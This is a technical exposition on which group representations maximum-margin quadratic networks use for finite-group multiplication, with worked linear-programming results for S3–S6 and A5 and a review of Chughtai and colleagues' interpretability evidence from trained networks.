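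If we scale the neurons so that each character appears in the logits multiplied by its dimension, the logit of c is, up to an overall constant, Σ dχ(abc⁻¹). This sum is |G| − 1 for the right answer and −1 for every wrong one. All input pairs therefore have the same margin and all wrong answers have the same logit, which completes the certificate.

The result is Theorem 9 of Morwani and colleagues. Suppose that all irreps of G are real, that the character condition holds, and that a one-hidden-layer quadratic network has at least 2Σd³ neurons. Then the largest L2,3 margin on the full multiplication table is

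γ* = 2/(3√(3|G|) · Σd^2.5).

In any network that reaches this margin, the weights of each active neuron come from a single non-trivial irrep, and every non-trivial irrep appears in at least one neuron.

The printed proof contains several slips, none of which affects the theorem. The formula for the weights τ has the wrong sign, and its derivation drops a factor of |G| and inverts a constant. The construction of θ* omits a factor of √d from the neurons' coefficients and the 4 from the difference of squares. In the character table for S5, the labels of the standard representation and its product with the sign representation are swapped. Both representations have dimension 4, so the swap changes none of the sums.

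The formula differs from the one for modular addition even when every irrep is one-dimensional. For example, strings of k bits under bitwise XOR form a group of n = 2ᵏ elements whose irreps are all real and one-dimensional. The maximum margin for this group is 2/(3√3·√n(n − 1)), which is √2 times what the modular addition formula gives for a group of size n. The difference arises because in modular addition a real wave divides its squared length equally between a complex irrep and its conjugate. Each half contributes (1/2)^(3/2) of the score that a single real irrep would, so the two together contribute 1/√2 of it.

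### What all maximum-margin networks share

The theorem leaves x, y and z free to vary from neuron to neuron, but the certificate determines the network's output completely. In any maximum-margin network, every input pair has margin γ* and all the wrong answers tie. Each active neuron also has output weights that sum to zero, because they come from a non-trivial irrep, so the logits for each input sum to zero. The logits must therefore be

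- γ*(1 − 1/|G|) for the right answer,
- −γ*/|G| for every wrong answer.

This is the same function as (γ*/|G|) Σ dχ(abc⁻¹). Two maximum-margin networks for the same group can have very different neurons but give identical logits on every input.

No irrep can be missing from such a network, for the same reason that no frequency can be missing in modular addition. We can also calculate how much of the norm each irrep must have. At the right answer, the component from an irrep of dimension d is γ*d²/|G|. A best neuron of length ℓ supplies an average of 2ℓ³/(3√3·|G|^(3/2)·√d). Dividing the first quantity by the second and substituting the value of γ* gives the total of ℓ³ over the irrep's neurons:

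share of the cubed norm = d^2.5/Σd^2.5.

These shares hold for every maximum-margin network, not only for θ*. They do not fix the number of neurons for each irrep, because a few long neurons can have the same total as many short ones. If all neurons had the same length, a two-dimensional irrep would have about 5.7 times as many neurons as a one-dimensional one, in line with the shares. In θ*, it has 8 times as many, and they are slightly shorter.

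### The calculation for S3

For S3, the sums run over the sign representation (d = 1) and the standard representation (d = 2):

- Σd³ = 1 + 8 = 9, so a width of 18 is enough;
- Σd^2.5 = 1 + 5.657 = 6.657;
- Σd^1.5 χ = −1 + 2.828 × 0 = −1 on the swaps;
- Σd^1.5 χ = 1 + 2.828 × (−1) = −1.828 on the 3-cycles.

Both character sums are negative, so the theorem applies. Dividing them by −6.657 gives the class weights, about 0.150 for each swap and 0.275 for each 3-cycle. The weights of the three swaps and two 3-cycles add up to 1, as they should.

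With these weights, m/√d is the same for both irreps. For the sign representation, d = 1 and m is 1 + 3 × 0.150 − 2 × 0.275, or about 0.901. For the standard representation, d = 2 and m is 1 + 0.275 = 1.275, so m/√d is also about 0.901. With equal weights of 0.2, m would be 1.2 for both, but m/√d would be 0.849 for the standard representation and 1.2 for the sign representation.

The maximum margin is 2/(3√18 × 6.657), or about 0.0236. The logits that produce it, before overall scaling, are:

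| Contribution to the logit of c | c = ab | abc⁻¹ is a swap | abc⁻¹ is a 3-cycle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sign character × 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| standard character × 2 | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| sum | 5 | −1 | −1 |

After scaling the network to norm 1, the right answer has a logit of about 0.0197 and every wrong answer has a logit of about −0.0039. The sign representation accounts for 1/6.657, or 15%, of the cubed norm, and the standard representation accounts for the other 85%. In θ*, this split gives two sign neurons of length 0.42 and sixteen standard neurons of length 0.38.

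We can also find these shares directly, by asking how best to divide a fixed norm between the two characters. Suppose that the sign representation gets a share s of the cubed norm. The right answer then leads the two kinds of wrong answer by

- 0.0524s + 0.0185(1 − s) where abc⁻¹ is a swap,
- 0.0278(1 − s) where abc⁻¹ is a 3-cycle.

With s = 0, the network uses the standard character alone. Its margin is 0.0185, limited by the swaps, while its lead over the 3-cycles is larger. Moving norm to the sign representation increases the lead over the swaps and reduces the lead over the 3-cycles. The smaller of the two leads is greatest when they are equal, which happens at s = 0.150 and gives a margin of 0.0236. The sign neurons contribute equally to the logits of the right answer and the 3-cycles, but the maximum margin requires them because they lower the logits of the swaps using the least norm.

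### An independent check

A result about tensors confirms the constant in the theorem. We can store a group's multiplication table as a three-dimensional array, or tensor, with a 1 at position (a, b, c) when c = ab and 0 elsewhere. We can write this tensor in many ways as a sum of pure products, each a function of a times a function of b times a function of c. The length of a pure product is the product of its factors' lengths, and the nuclear norm is the smallest possible total length of the products in such a sum. *On the Nuclear Norm and the Singular Value Decomposition of Tensors* (Derksen, 2013) proves that for any finite group this norm equals √|G| · Σd^2.5, where the sum includes the trivial irrep.

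A quadratic neuron's cross term, 2u(a)v(b)w(c), is also a pure product. If u, v and w each have length r, the cross term has length 2r³, and the neuron adds (√3·r)³ = 3√3·r³ to the cubed norm of the network. If the three lengths are unequal, the neuron adds more to the cubed norm for a cross term of the same length. The pure products from a network of norm 1 therefore have a total length of at most 2/(3√3).

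If all wrong answers get the same score and the margin is γ, the cross terms must sum to γ times the nontrivial part of the multiplication array. Derksen's result shows that this requires a total length of at least γ√|G| · Σd^2.5, where the sum excludes the trivial irrep. Setting this bound equal to 2/(3√3) gives the margin in the theorem.

The exponent 2.5 comes from the decomposition with the smallest total length, in which an irrep of dimension d contributes d³ products, each of length √(|G|/d). Their total length is √|G| · d^2.5, so larger irreps need more of the norm mainly because multiplying their matrices takes more products.

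This check does not depend on the character condition, but it assumes that all wrong answers have equal logits. The condition ensures that equal wrong logits are the best choice. When some class violates the condition, the formula still gives the largest margin among networks with equal wrong logits, but a network with unequal wrong logits has a larger margin.

The memorizing network makes the array from |G|² products of length 1, one for each entry in the multiplication table. By the same comparison, its margin is smaller than the maximum by a factor of |G|^1.5/Σd^2.5, which is about 2.2 for S3. Since no irrep has a dimension above √|G|, this factor is always greater than the fourth root of |G|, so it grows without limit as the groups get larger.

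### Fewer neurons or a smaller norm

The theorem's width of 2Σd³ comes from the ordinary way of multiplying d × d matrices, which takes d³ products of numbers. Volker Strassen's algorithm, the best-known faster method, multiplies 2 × 2 matrices with seven products instead of eight. In principle, a network could use it to reduce the number of neurons it needs.

A maximum-margin network cannot use Strassen's method to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven products instead of eight. Derksen notes that the seven products in one symmetric form of the method have a total length of 12 + 2√2, or about 14.8, compared with 8 for the ordinary method. If a network for S3 used these seven products for the standard representation and still gave all the wrong answers equal scores, its margin would be at most 0.0137 instead of 0.0236.

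No other method with fewer than d³ products would reach the maximum either. In a maximum-margin network all neurons are rank-one, and the overlap between the cross terms of two such neurons for the same irrep, with vectors x, y, z and x′, y′, z′, is (x·x′)²(y·y′)²(z·z′)². This overlap is never negative, so one neuron's contribution cannot cancel part of another's. Each neuron can then supply at most 1/d³ of the irrep's component, so the irrep needs at least d³ neurons. For S3, the standard representation needs at least eight neurons, and the sign representation needs two because a single sign neuron also produces an unwanted term that depends only on c. The smallest width for S3 is therefore between 10 and 18.

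For cyclic groups, *Sequential Group Composition* gives a lower bound on the width needed for perfect learning. With two inputs and an odd prime p, the bound is 3(p − 1), compared with the 4(p − 1) neurons in the modular addition theorem.

Some trained networks do find the shorter methods. In *Learning words in groups*, Shutman, Louidor and Tessler (2025) studied a network that multiplies pairs of hidden values instead of squaring their sum, so each hidden unit makes one pure product. After they trained it on group multiplication, the number of products it used for an irrep often matched the smallest number possible, in the dimensions where that number is known. They conclude that these networks carry out efficient matrix multiplication in Strassen's sense.

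This is consistent with the margin theorem because the link between training and the margin relies on cross-entropy, whereas Shutman and colleagues minimized the squared error, mostly with plain gradient descent and no penalty on the weights. Their networks still organized their weights by irrep, so a network can learn irreps without maximizing the L2,3 margin. The number and lengths of its neurons therefore test the theorem more specifically than the presence of irreps alone.

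## Which representations the margin keeps in S3, S4, S5, A5 and S6

The character condition requires Σd^1.5 χ(C) to be negative on every class C other than the identity. If the sum is positive on some class, a network that gives that class lower logits than the other wrong answers can have a larger margin than the network in which all wrong answers tie. The maximum-margin network may then not need every irrep.

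### The subset theorem

In an appendix, Morwani and colleagues extend the theorem to such groups. Each neuron still uses a single irrep, but only some irreps appear in the network. Only some conjugacy classes are "on the margin", meaning that an incorrect answer c has the highest logit of all incorrect answers when abc⁻¹ is in one of them.

The method starts with a guess. We pick a set of non-trivial irreps and an equal number of classes other than the identity, then solve two systems of linear equations:

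- the first gives class weights, confined to the chosen classes, that make m/√d equal for all the chosen irreps;
- the second gives multipliers for the chosen irreps' characters that make the wrong logits equal on all the chosen classes.

The guess is correct if no weight or multiplier in the solutions is negative, no omitted irrep has a larger m/√d than the chosen ones, and no omitted class has higher logits than the chosen ones. The network and the weights then certify each other as before. Choosing every irrep and every class gives the original theorem.

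The appendix does not prove that a correct guess exists for every group. Searching for one by hand is also slow, since S6 has 10 non-trivial irreps and 10 non-identity conjugacy classes, which allow 184,755 guesses.

### A linear program

We can replace the search with a linear program, which maximizes a linear quantity under linear constraints. Morwani and colleagues do not use this formulation. We derived the program, and the results for A5 and S6 below, from the lemmas in their proof.

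Suppose an irrep of dimension d has a share s of the network's cubed norm, spread over rank-one neurons so that their logits are proportional to its character. The score of a best neuron tells us the size of those logits. Apart from a constant 2/(3√3·|G|^1.5) that is the same for all irreps, the contribution to the logit of c is

λχ(abc⁻¹), with λ = s/d^1.5.

The network's logits are then proportional to F = Σλχ, summed over the non-trivial irreps. The program is to choose the multipliers λ to maximize

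F(identity) − the largest F(C) on any other class,

subject to λ ≥ 0 and Σλd^1.5 = 1. The second constraint says that the shares of the cubed norm add up to 1. If V is the largest value, the network has margin

2V/(3√3·|G|^1.5).

This only compares networks whose logits are sums of characters. To compare V with every other quadratic network, take any non-negative class weights that add up to 1, and write ω(C) = |C|τ(C) for the total weight of class C. An average of the wrong logits is at most the highest one, so

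F(identity) − max F(C) ≤ F(identity) − Σω(C)F(C) = Σλd^1.5 · (m/√d) ≤ the largest m/√d of any irrep.

The last quantity is the single-neuron bound from the margin theorem, which limits the margin of all quadratic networks. Finding the weights that minimize this bound is a second linear program, the dual of the first, and by linear programming duality its optimum is also V. The dual variables are therefore the class weights of the certificate.

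A certificate therefore exists for every finite group whose irreps are all real, whether or not the character condition holds. The maximum margin is 2V/(3√3·|G|^1.5) for any network with at least 2d³ neurons for each irrep with a positive λ. An irrep whose m/√d is below V cannot appear in a maximum-margin network, and a class whose logits are below the highest wrong logits has weight zero. When the character condition holds, each λ is proportional to d and V = |G|/Σd^2.5.

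The program also makes it easy to see what each irrep contributes. For each unit of cubed norm, an irrep gives the right answer a lead of

(d − χ(C))/d^1.5

over the wrong answers of class C. The best network mixes irreps to make its smallest lead as large as possible.

### Groups that keep every irrep

For permutation groups, half of the character condition holds automatically. Multiplying an irrep by the sign representation gives an irrep of the same dimension, called its sign twist, whose character has the opposite sign on odd permutations. The two cancel in Σd^1.5 χ there. An irrep that is its own sign twist has character 0 on odd permutations. The sign representation is the twist of the trivial one, which the sum leaves out, so it has nothing to cancel with. The sum is therefore exactly −1 on every odd class of every permutation group, and only the even classes need checking:

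| Value of Σd^1.5 χ | double transpositions | 3-cycles | 5-cycles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S3 | – | −1.83 | – |
| S4 | −3.74 | −1.83 | – |
| S5 | −6.03 | −5.36 | −0.30 |

A double transposition, such as (12)(34), swaps two separate pairs. All the sums are negative, so maximum-margin networks for these three groups use every non-trivial irrep.

S5 only just passes. On the 5-cycles, the sign representation contributes 1, the two 4-dimensional irreps contribute −8 each and the 6-dimensional one contributes 14.70, for a sum of −0.30. An exponent of 1.57 instead of 1.5 would make the sum positive. The 5-cycles account for 24 of the 119 wrong answers but get only 2.7% of the class weight, so lowering their logits further would hardly change the margin.

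The theorem's formula also predicts that the sign representation's share of the cubed norm shrinks as the groups grow, from 15% in S3 to 2.6% in S4 and 0.4% in S5.

The dihedral groups, which are the symmetry groups of regular polygons, all satisfy the condition. Their irreps have dimension 1 or 2. At some element other than the identity, let A be the sum of the non-trivial one-dimensional characters and B the sum of the two-dimensional ones. Since Σdχ = −1, we have A + 2B = −1, and therefore

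Σd^1.5 χ = A + 2√2·B = A − √2(1 + A).

Here 1 + A is the sum of all the one-dimensional characters, which is either 0 or the number of one-dimensional irreps. If the sum is 0, Σd^1.5 χ is −1. Otherwise, A is not negative and Σd^1.5 χ is at most −√2. The same argument works for any group whose irreps are all real and at most two-dimensional.

### A5 drops its largest irrep

A5 is the group of the 60 even permutations of five objects. It has four non-trivial irreps, two of dimension 3 and one each of dimensions 4 and 5. The group is also the rotation group of the icosahedron, and both 3-dimensional irreps come from these rotations. They differ in which 5-cycles are turns of 72 degrees and which are turns of 144 degrees. The characters below are from Groupprops' *Linear representation theory of alternating group:A5*, a page on a group theory wiki:

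| Irrep | identity | double transpositions (15) | 3-cycles (20) | 5-cycles, first class (12) | 5-cycles, second class (12) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| first 3-dimensional | 3 | −1 | 0 | −0.618 | 1.618 |
| second 3-dimensional | 3 | −1 | 0 | 1.618 | −0.618 |
| 4-dimensional | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 5-dimensional | 5 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Σd^1.5 χ | 119.08 | 0.79 | −3.18 | −2.80 | −2.80 |

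In A5, the sum is positive on the double transpositions, so the condition fails, although S5 satisfies it easily on the same class. In S5, the 6-dimensional irrep has character −2 there and contributes −29.4, which outweighs the 22.4 from the two 5-dimensional irreps. In A5, the 6-dimensional irrep splits into two 3-dimensional ones. Because the factor is d^1.5 rather than d, together they contribute only −10.4, while the single 5-dimensional irrep contributes 11.2.

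The leads per unit of cubed norm show which irrep to drop:

| Irreps | double transpositions | 3-cycles | 5-cycles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| both 3-dimensional, in equal shares | 0.770 | 0.577 | 0.481 |
| 4-dimensional | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 5-dimensional | 0.358 | 0.537 | 0.447 |
| best mixture | 0.695 | 0.521 | 0.521 |

The pair of 3-dimensional irreps gives a larger lead over every class than the 5-dimensional irrep does. Any norm in 5-dimensional neurons would therefore increase the margin more if it were in 3-dimensional ones, so the maximum-margin network has no 5-dimensional neurons. It also needs the 4-dimensional irrep, which gives the largest lead over the 5-cycles.

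To find the mixture, we require equal logits on the 3-cycles and on both classes of 5-cycles. This forces the multipliers of the two 3-dimensional irreps and the 4-dimensional one into the ratio 2:2:1. If the multipliers are 2r, 2r and r, then F is

- 16r at the identity,
- −4r on the double transpositions,
- r on the 3-cycles and the 5-cycles.

The right answer leads by 15r. The norm constraint is (4 × 5.196 + 8)r = 1, which gives r = 0.0347 and V = 0.521. Each 3-dimensional irrep has 36% of the cubed norm, and the 4-dimensional one has 28%. A network that uses all four irreps and scores all the wrong answers equally has a value of 60/119.08, or 0.504.

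The dual weights confirm that 0.521 is the maximum. Put a total weight of 0.416 on the 3-cycles and 0.584 on the 5-cycles, with the latter divided equally between the two classes. The values of m/√d are then

- (3 − 0.584 × 0.5)/5.196 = 0.521 for each 3-dimensional irrep,
- (4 − 0.416 + 0.584)/8 = 0.521 for the 4-dimensional irrep,
- (5 + 0.416)/11.180 = 0.484 for the 5-dimensional irrep.

No neuron scores above 0.521, so no network can have a larger margin. The 5-dimensional irrep scores strictly below 0.521. Both the mixture and the weights are unique.

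However, using the 5-dimensional irrep lowers the margin only slightly. Each unit of cubed norm in that irrep contributes 0.484 instead of 0.521, a loss of 7%. A network could put 10% of its cubed norm into 5-dimensional neurons and still have 99.3% of the maximum margin. Even the network with all four irreps reaches 97%. The margin argument therefore clearly predicts that the irrep will be missing only when a trained network comes very close to the maximum.

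### S6 drops the sign representation

S6, the group of all 720 permutations of six objects, has one sign representation, four irreps of dimension 5, two of dimension 9, two of dimension 10 and one of dimension 16. The characters in Groupprops' *Linear representation theory of symmetric group:S6* make Σd^1.5 χ positive on two classes of even permutations. The sum is about 10.3 on cycle type (4,2), a 4-cycle and a separate swap, and 11 on the 5-cycles, cycle type (5,1). These failures are much larger than the one in A5.

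The leads are easiest to compare if irreps of the same dimension have equal shares. The table's 3-cycle column also covers permutations made of two 3-cycles, because their leads are the same.

| Irreps | double transpositions (45) | 3-cycles and pairs of 3-cycles (80) | type (4,2) (90) | 5-cycles (144) | odd permutations (360) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sign | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5-dimensional | 0.358 | 0.402 | 0.537 | 0.447 | 0.447 |
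| 9-dimensional | 0.296 | 0.333 | 0.296 | 0.370 | 0.333 |
| 10-dimensional | 0.379 | 0.285 | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.316 |
| 16-dimensional | 0.250 | 0.281 | 0.250 | 0.234 | 0.250 |
| best mixture | 0.365 | 0.365 | 0.466 | 0.405 | 0.405 |

The 9- and 16-dimensional irreps have smaller leads than the 5-dimensional ones in every column, so they drop out for the same reason as the 5-dimensional irrep of A5. On their own, the 5-dimensional irreps have a smallest lead of 0.358, which occurs on the double transpositions. The 10-dimensional irreps have a slightly larger lead on that class, so including some of them raises the smallest lead.

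The sign representation drops out for another reason. Sign neurons would use up norm without increasing the smallest lead. They give a large lead over odd permutations and none over even ones, but in the best mixture the odd permutations already have lower logits than the double transpositions and 3-cycles.

The logits on the double transpositions, the 3-cycles and the pairs of 3-cycles are equal only if the multipliers for the 5- and 10-dimensional irreps are in the ratio 3:1. With multipliers of 3r and r, F is 80r at the identity, 8r on those three classes, −12r on cycle type (4,2) and 0 on all other classes. The lead is 72r, and the norm constraint gives r = 0.00507, so V = 0.365. The 5-dimensional irreps together have 68% of the cubed norm, and the 10-dimensional ones have 32%.

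For the dual certificate, we put a weight of 0.845 on the double transpositions and 0.078 each on the 3-cycles and the pairs of 3-cycles. Then m/√d is 0.365 for all the 5- and 10-dimensional irreps, 0.302 for the 9-dimensional ones, 0.255 for the 16-dimensional one and 0 for the sign representation.

A network that uses every irrep and gives all the wrong answers the same score reaches a margin of 720/2367, or 0.304. Omitting irreps therefore raises the margin by 20%, compared with 3% in A5. Including the wrong irrep also lowers the margin more than it does in A5. Each 1% of the cubed norm in 16-dimensional neurons lowers the largest attainable margin by 0.3%, and each 1% in sign neurons lowers it by 1%.

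Unlike in A5, the best mixture is not unique. The six irreps form three sign-twist pairs, with two pairs of dimension 5 and one of dimension 10. Within a pair, the characters agree on even permutations and have opposite signs on odd ones. Because no odd class has weight in the certificate, norm can move from one member of a pair to the other until the logit of some odd class rises to the highest wrong logit. Only the total multiplier for each pair is fixed, and the three totals are in the ratio 3:3:1.

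A maximum-margin network can even use just one irrep from each pair. One such choice consists of

- the sign twist of the standard representation,
- the 5-dimensional irrep whose character is −3 on products of three separate swaps,
- either 10-dimensional irrep.

With multipliers 6r, 6r and 2r, the identity and the even classes have the same F as before, and no odd class has F above 8r. This network needs at most 2,500 neurons, while the construction with every non-trivial irrep uses 16,110. Some other choices fail; for example, if the network uses the standard representation but not its sign twist, no choice of one irrep from each of the other pairs keeps F at or below 8r on all the odd classes.

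### Predictions for the five groups

| Group | Non-trivial irreps, by dimension | Largest Σd^1.5 χ | Share of cubed norm in a maximum-margin network | V | Maximum margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S3 | 1, 2 | −1 | 1: 15%; 2: 85% | 0.901 | 2.36 × 10⁻² |
| S4 | 1, 2, 3, 3 | −1 | 1: 2.6%; 2: 15.0%; 3: 82.4% | 0.634 | 2.08 × 10⁻³ |
| S5 | 1, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 | −0.30 | 1: 0.4%; 4: 24.2%; 5: 42.2%; 6: 33.3% | 0.453 | 1.33 × 10⁻⁴ |
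| A5 | 3, 3, 4, 5 | +0.79 | 3: 72.2%; 4: 27.8%; 5: none | 0.521 | 4.32 × 10⁻⁴ |
| S6 | 1, 5 (four), 9 (two), 10 (two), 16 | +11 | 5: 68.0%; 10: 32.0%; 1, 9 and 16: none | 0.365 | 7.27 × 10⁻⁶ |

The third column is the largest sum on any class other than the identity. The shares combine all irreps of the same dimension.

### Groups outside the theorem

Like the margin theorem, the linear program assumes that all the irreps are real. This excludes groups with a complex irrep or a quaternionic one (real character, no real matrix form), such as cyclic groups of composite order and A4, the group of even permutations of four objects, which has two complex one-dimensional irreps. A separate theorem covers cyclic groups of prime order.

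The limit to real irreps comes from the margin theorem, not from what networks learn. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* analyzes training without requiring real irreps. Its experiments use a group of 21 elements whose non-trivial irreps are all complex, and the trained neurons still concentrate on one irrep and its conjugate.

Complex irreps would probably need only a small change to the program. As in modular addition, the split between an irrep and its conjugate lowers a neuron's best score by a factor of √2. The same factor appears in the training analysis, in the bound on what a single irrep can contribute. If we include this factor in the cost of each complex irrep, the program reproduces the known maximum margin for addition modulo a prime.

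Quaternionic irreps require a different kind of neuron. With real weights, a neuron's coefficient matrix for the two-dimensional irrep of the quaternion group is a real combination of the matrices for 1, i, j and k, so it is itself a quaternion. Every nonzero quaternion has an inverse, so the matrix has rank two whenever it is nonzero. The training paper summarizes its theorem as giving rank-one matrices for every finite group, which cannot be right for this irrep.

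Measurements on trained networks are consistent with this. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) rewrites complex d × d matrices as real ones of twice the size, which also doubles their rank. The coefficient matrices it finds have rank about one for real irreps, two for complex and four for quaternionic.

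## The view that trained networks multiply representation matrices

The margin theorems describe an ideal network, so researchers have to examine the internals of trained networks to find out what those networks do. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) did this for seven groups and concluded that the networks turn a and b into matrices, multiply the matrices, and compare the result with every possible answer. Nanda and others had already found that a transformer trained on addition modulo 113 used sines, cosines and trigonometric identities. This fits the same description, because adding two angles is equivalent to multiplying two rotation matrices.

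### The algorithm

Chughtai and colleagues call the algorithm "group composition via representations". For an irrep R, it has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices R(a) and R(b).
2. Multiply them, which gives R(ab).
3. Give each c the logit tr(R(ab)R(c⁻¹)), which equals χ(abc⁻¹).

The correct answer gets the highest logit because the trace of a d × d representation matrix is largest when the matrix is the identity. Every element of a finite group gives the identity when raised to some power, so the eigenvalues of its matrix are complex numbers of absolute value 1. The trace is the sum of the d eigenvalues, so it reaches d only when they all equal 1, which means that the matrix is the identity. When c = ab, abc⁻¹ is the identity element and the logit is d. If the irrep is faithful, meaning that different elements have different matrices, every other c has a lower logit. A network can also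 add the logits from several irreps, since each is highest at the correct answer.

Take the product (13)(12) in S3, using the standard representation with s = √3/2 and a semicolon between the rows of each matrix:

R(13)R(12) = [−½, −s; −s, ½] · [−½, s; s, ½] = [−½, −s; s, −½].

The top left entry, for example, is (−½)(−½) + (−s)(s) = ¼ − ¾ = −½. The result is R(123), a rotation by 120 degrees, and (13)(12) is indeed (123). For the third step, R(c⁻¹) is the transpose of R(c), so the trace is the sum of the products of matching entries in R(123) and R(c):

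| Candidate c | Products of matching entries | Logit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (123) | ¼ + ¾ + ¾ + ¼ | 2 |
| e | −½ + 0 + 0 − ½ | −1 |
| (132) | ¼ − ¾ − ¾ + ¼ | −1 |
| (12) | ¼ − ¾ + ¾ − ¼ | 0 |
| (13) | ¼ + ¾ − ¾ − ¼ | 0 |
| (23) | −½ + 0 + 0 + ½ | 0 |

Most of this computation is easy for a neural network. The embeddings can store R(a) and R(b) as a lookup table. The last step is linear in the entries of R(ab), so the output weights only need to store R(c⁻¹). The hidden layer has to do the second step, computing R(a)R(b), because it is the only step that multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input.

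### The networks

The seven groups were addition modulo 113 and modulo 118, the symmetry groups of the regular 59-gon and 61-gon, S5, S6 and A5. For each group, Chughtai and colleagues trained four ReLU networks and four one-layer transformers from different random seeds. They trained another 50 ReLU networks on S5.

The ReLU network has separate 256-dimensional embeddings for a and b, because the order of multiplication matters. A linear layer without a bias feeds both into 128 hidden neurons. The transformer takes a, b and an equals sign as input, using a shared embedding, and has four attention heads and 512 hidden neurons. The main setup used 40% of the multiplication table for training and the rest for testing. Training lasted 250,000 passes over the training data, with the AdamW optimizer and a weight decay of 1.

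The S5 networks fitted their training pairs early but got the held-out pairs right only much later, a pattern known as grokking. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the sum of squared weights peaked after about 2,000 passes through the training data, then fell while the training loss stayed flat. The test loss dropped only after about 87,000 passes. Weight decay was apparently replacing a memorized solution with one that had smaller weights and fitted the training data equally well.

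### Evidence from one S5 network

If the account is right, the logits should be a weighted sum of characters, which is possible to check without looking inside the network. Chughtai and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the logits for all a, b and c and the values of χ(abc⁻¹). It was 0.767 for the standard representation, 0.509 for the sign representation and zero for the other four non-trivial irreps. Different characters are orthogonal, so the squares of these similarities add up, and the two characters explain about 85% of the variance in 1.7 million logits. Using only these two characters as the logits reduced the test loss by 70%. (The paper also reports that removing the other 15% left the loss unchanged, which seems to be the same test with a different result.)

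The weights contain the same two irreps. The standard representation accounts for 93.0% of the variance of both input embeddings, and the sign representation accounts for the other 7.0%. In the output weights, the standard representation accounts for 84.5% and the sign representation for 9.6%, with 6% left over. Random weights would have about 13% of their variance in the standard representation and 1% in the sign representation.

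The hidden neurons split cleanly into 119 for the standard representation, 7 for the sign representation and 2 that never fire. Chughtai and colleagues then asked how much of each neuron's activation comes from R(a), R(b) and R(ab). For the sign neurons, each accounts for a third. This is what a single ReLU produces when its inputs are two signs, s and t, because

max(0, s + t) = ½(1 + s + t + st).

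For the standard neurons, R(a) accounts for 39.6% of the variance, R(b) for 37.1% and R(ab) for only 11.3%, with about 12% unexplained.

From the R(ab) part of the activations, Chughtai and colleagues recovered the standard representation's matrices with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸. That is weaker evidence than it sounds. They had already projected the activations onto the space that the entries of R(ab) span, so the small error mainly shows that the neurons cover all 16 dimensions of that space. The R(ab) part could be present without the network using it, which makes the ablations, in which they removed or replaced parts of the network, more important:

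| Change to the network | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| none | 0.0000024 |
| remove the standard R(ab) from the hidden layer | 7.55 |
| remove the sign R(ab) from the hidden layer | 0.0009 |
| replace the hidden activations with exact entries of R(ab) | 0.0000007 |
| remove the standard character from the logits | 7.23 |
| remove the sign character from the logits | 0.0006 |
| remove both characters from the logits | 7.60 |
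| keep only the part of the output weights outside both irreps | 4.80 |

Guessing uniformly among 120 answers would give a loss of 4.79. Removing R(a), R(b) or the unexplained part of the hidden activations did not change the loss. The network therefore depends almost entirely on R(ab), which accounts for 11% of the variance in its standard neurons. It works better when exact matrix entries replace those neurons.

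The results for the other groups support the same conclusion. When Chughtai and colleagues kept only the R(ab) part of the hidden layer, the average loss of the ReLU networks fell by a factor of 4 to 46 for the five non-commutative groups. For the two kinds of modular addition, it rose but stayed below 0.01. The logits fit less well, with characters explaining between 25% and 85% of their variance in the 40 networks trained on non-commutative groups. The S5 network described above is at the top of that range. Chughtai and colleagues attribute the unexplained variance to by-products of multiplying with ReLUs.

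The fact that a network's logits are made of characters is not enough to show how the network computes them. The margin theorem derives the same kind of logits without assuming that the network multiplies representation matrices, and Stander and colleagues attribute them to counts of shared cosets. The ablations show that the network needs R(ab), but not that it computes R(ab) by multiplying R(a) and R(b).

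### Do all networks learn the same thing?

Chughtai and colleagues wanted to test the universality hypothesis, which holds that different networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. If the hypothesis is true, researchers can study one small network and expect the findings to apply to others. Group composition is a good test because the possible features, the irreps, are known in advance.

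"A Toy Model of Universality" distinguishes two forms of the universality hypothesis. In the strong form, similar training always produces the same features and circuits. In the weak form, only the underlying principles are shared. The paper reports evidence for the weak form and against the strong one, since all the networks appeared to use the same algorithm but differed in which irreps they used, how many, and the order in which they learned them.

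Modular addition and the polygon groups offer many irreps of similar size, and no two networks of the same type chose the same set:

| Group | Non-trivial real irreps | Used by each ReLU network | Used by each transformer | Networks using the sign representation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| addition modulo 113 | 56 | 10–15 | 3–4 | none exists |
| addition modulo 118 | 59 | 11–12 | 3–5 | 5 of 8 |
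| 59-gon | 30 | 9–12 | 3–5 | 5 of 8 |
| 61-gon | 31 | 11–15 | 3–9 | 6 of 8 |

For addition modulo 118, the sign representation sends even numbers to 1 and odd numbers to −1. For the symmetries of the polygons, it sends rotations to 1 and reflections to −1.

The other three groups have few enough irreps to list. The letters a and b are the labels that Chughtai and colleagues use for irreps of the same dimension:

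| Group | Irrep | ReLU networks (of 4) | Transformers (of 4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S5 | sign | 4 | 4 |
| | standard, dimension 4 | 4 | 2 |
| | sign twist of standard, dimension 4 | 1 | 2 |
| | dimension 5, a | 1 | 0 |
| | dimension 5, b | 1 | 0 |
| | dimension 6 | 0 | 0 |
| A5 | dimension 3, a | 4 | 3 |
| | dimension 3, b | 3 | 3 |
| | dimension 4 | 4 | 1 |
| | dimension 5 | 2 | 1 |
| S6 | sign | 3 | 3 |
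| | standard, dimension 5 | 4 | 0 |
| | sign twist of standard, dimension 5 | 3 | 0 |
| | dimension 5, a | 2 | 0 |
| | dimension 5, b | 4 | 4 |
| | dimensions 9, 10 and 16 | 0 | 0 |

In S6, every network used at least one 5-dimensional irrep, and none used a larger one. One transformer used a single 5-dimensional irrep and nothing else. In A5, three of the eight networks used the 5-dimensional irrep, but one of these was a transformer that had not learned the task properly (test loss 0.195).

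These counts only show which irreps are present. Chughtai and colleagues counted an irrep if its similarity with the logits was above 0.005, or 0.0025% of the variance, so the lists could include irreps that contribute almost nothing. The lists are more reliable about which irreps are absent. In the S6 networks, the listed irreps account for about 99% or more of the variance of the input embeddings, so the larger irreps account for almost none of it.

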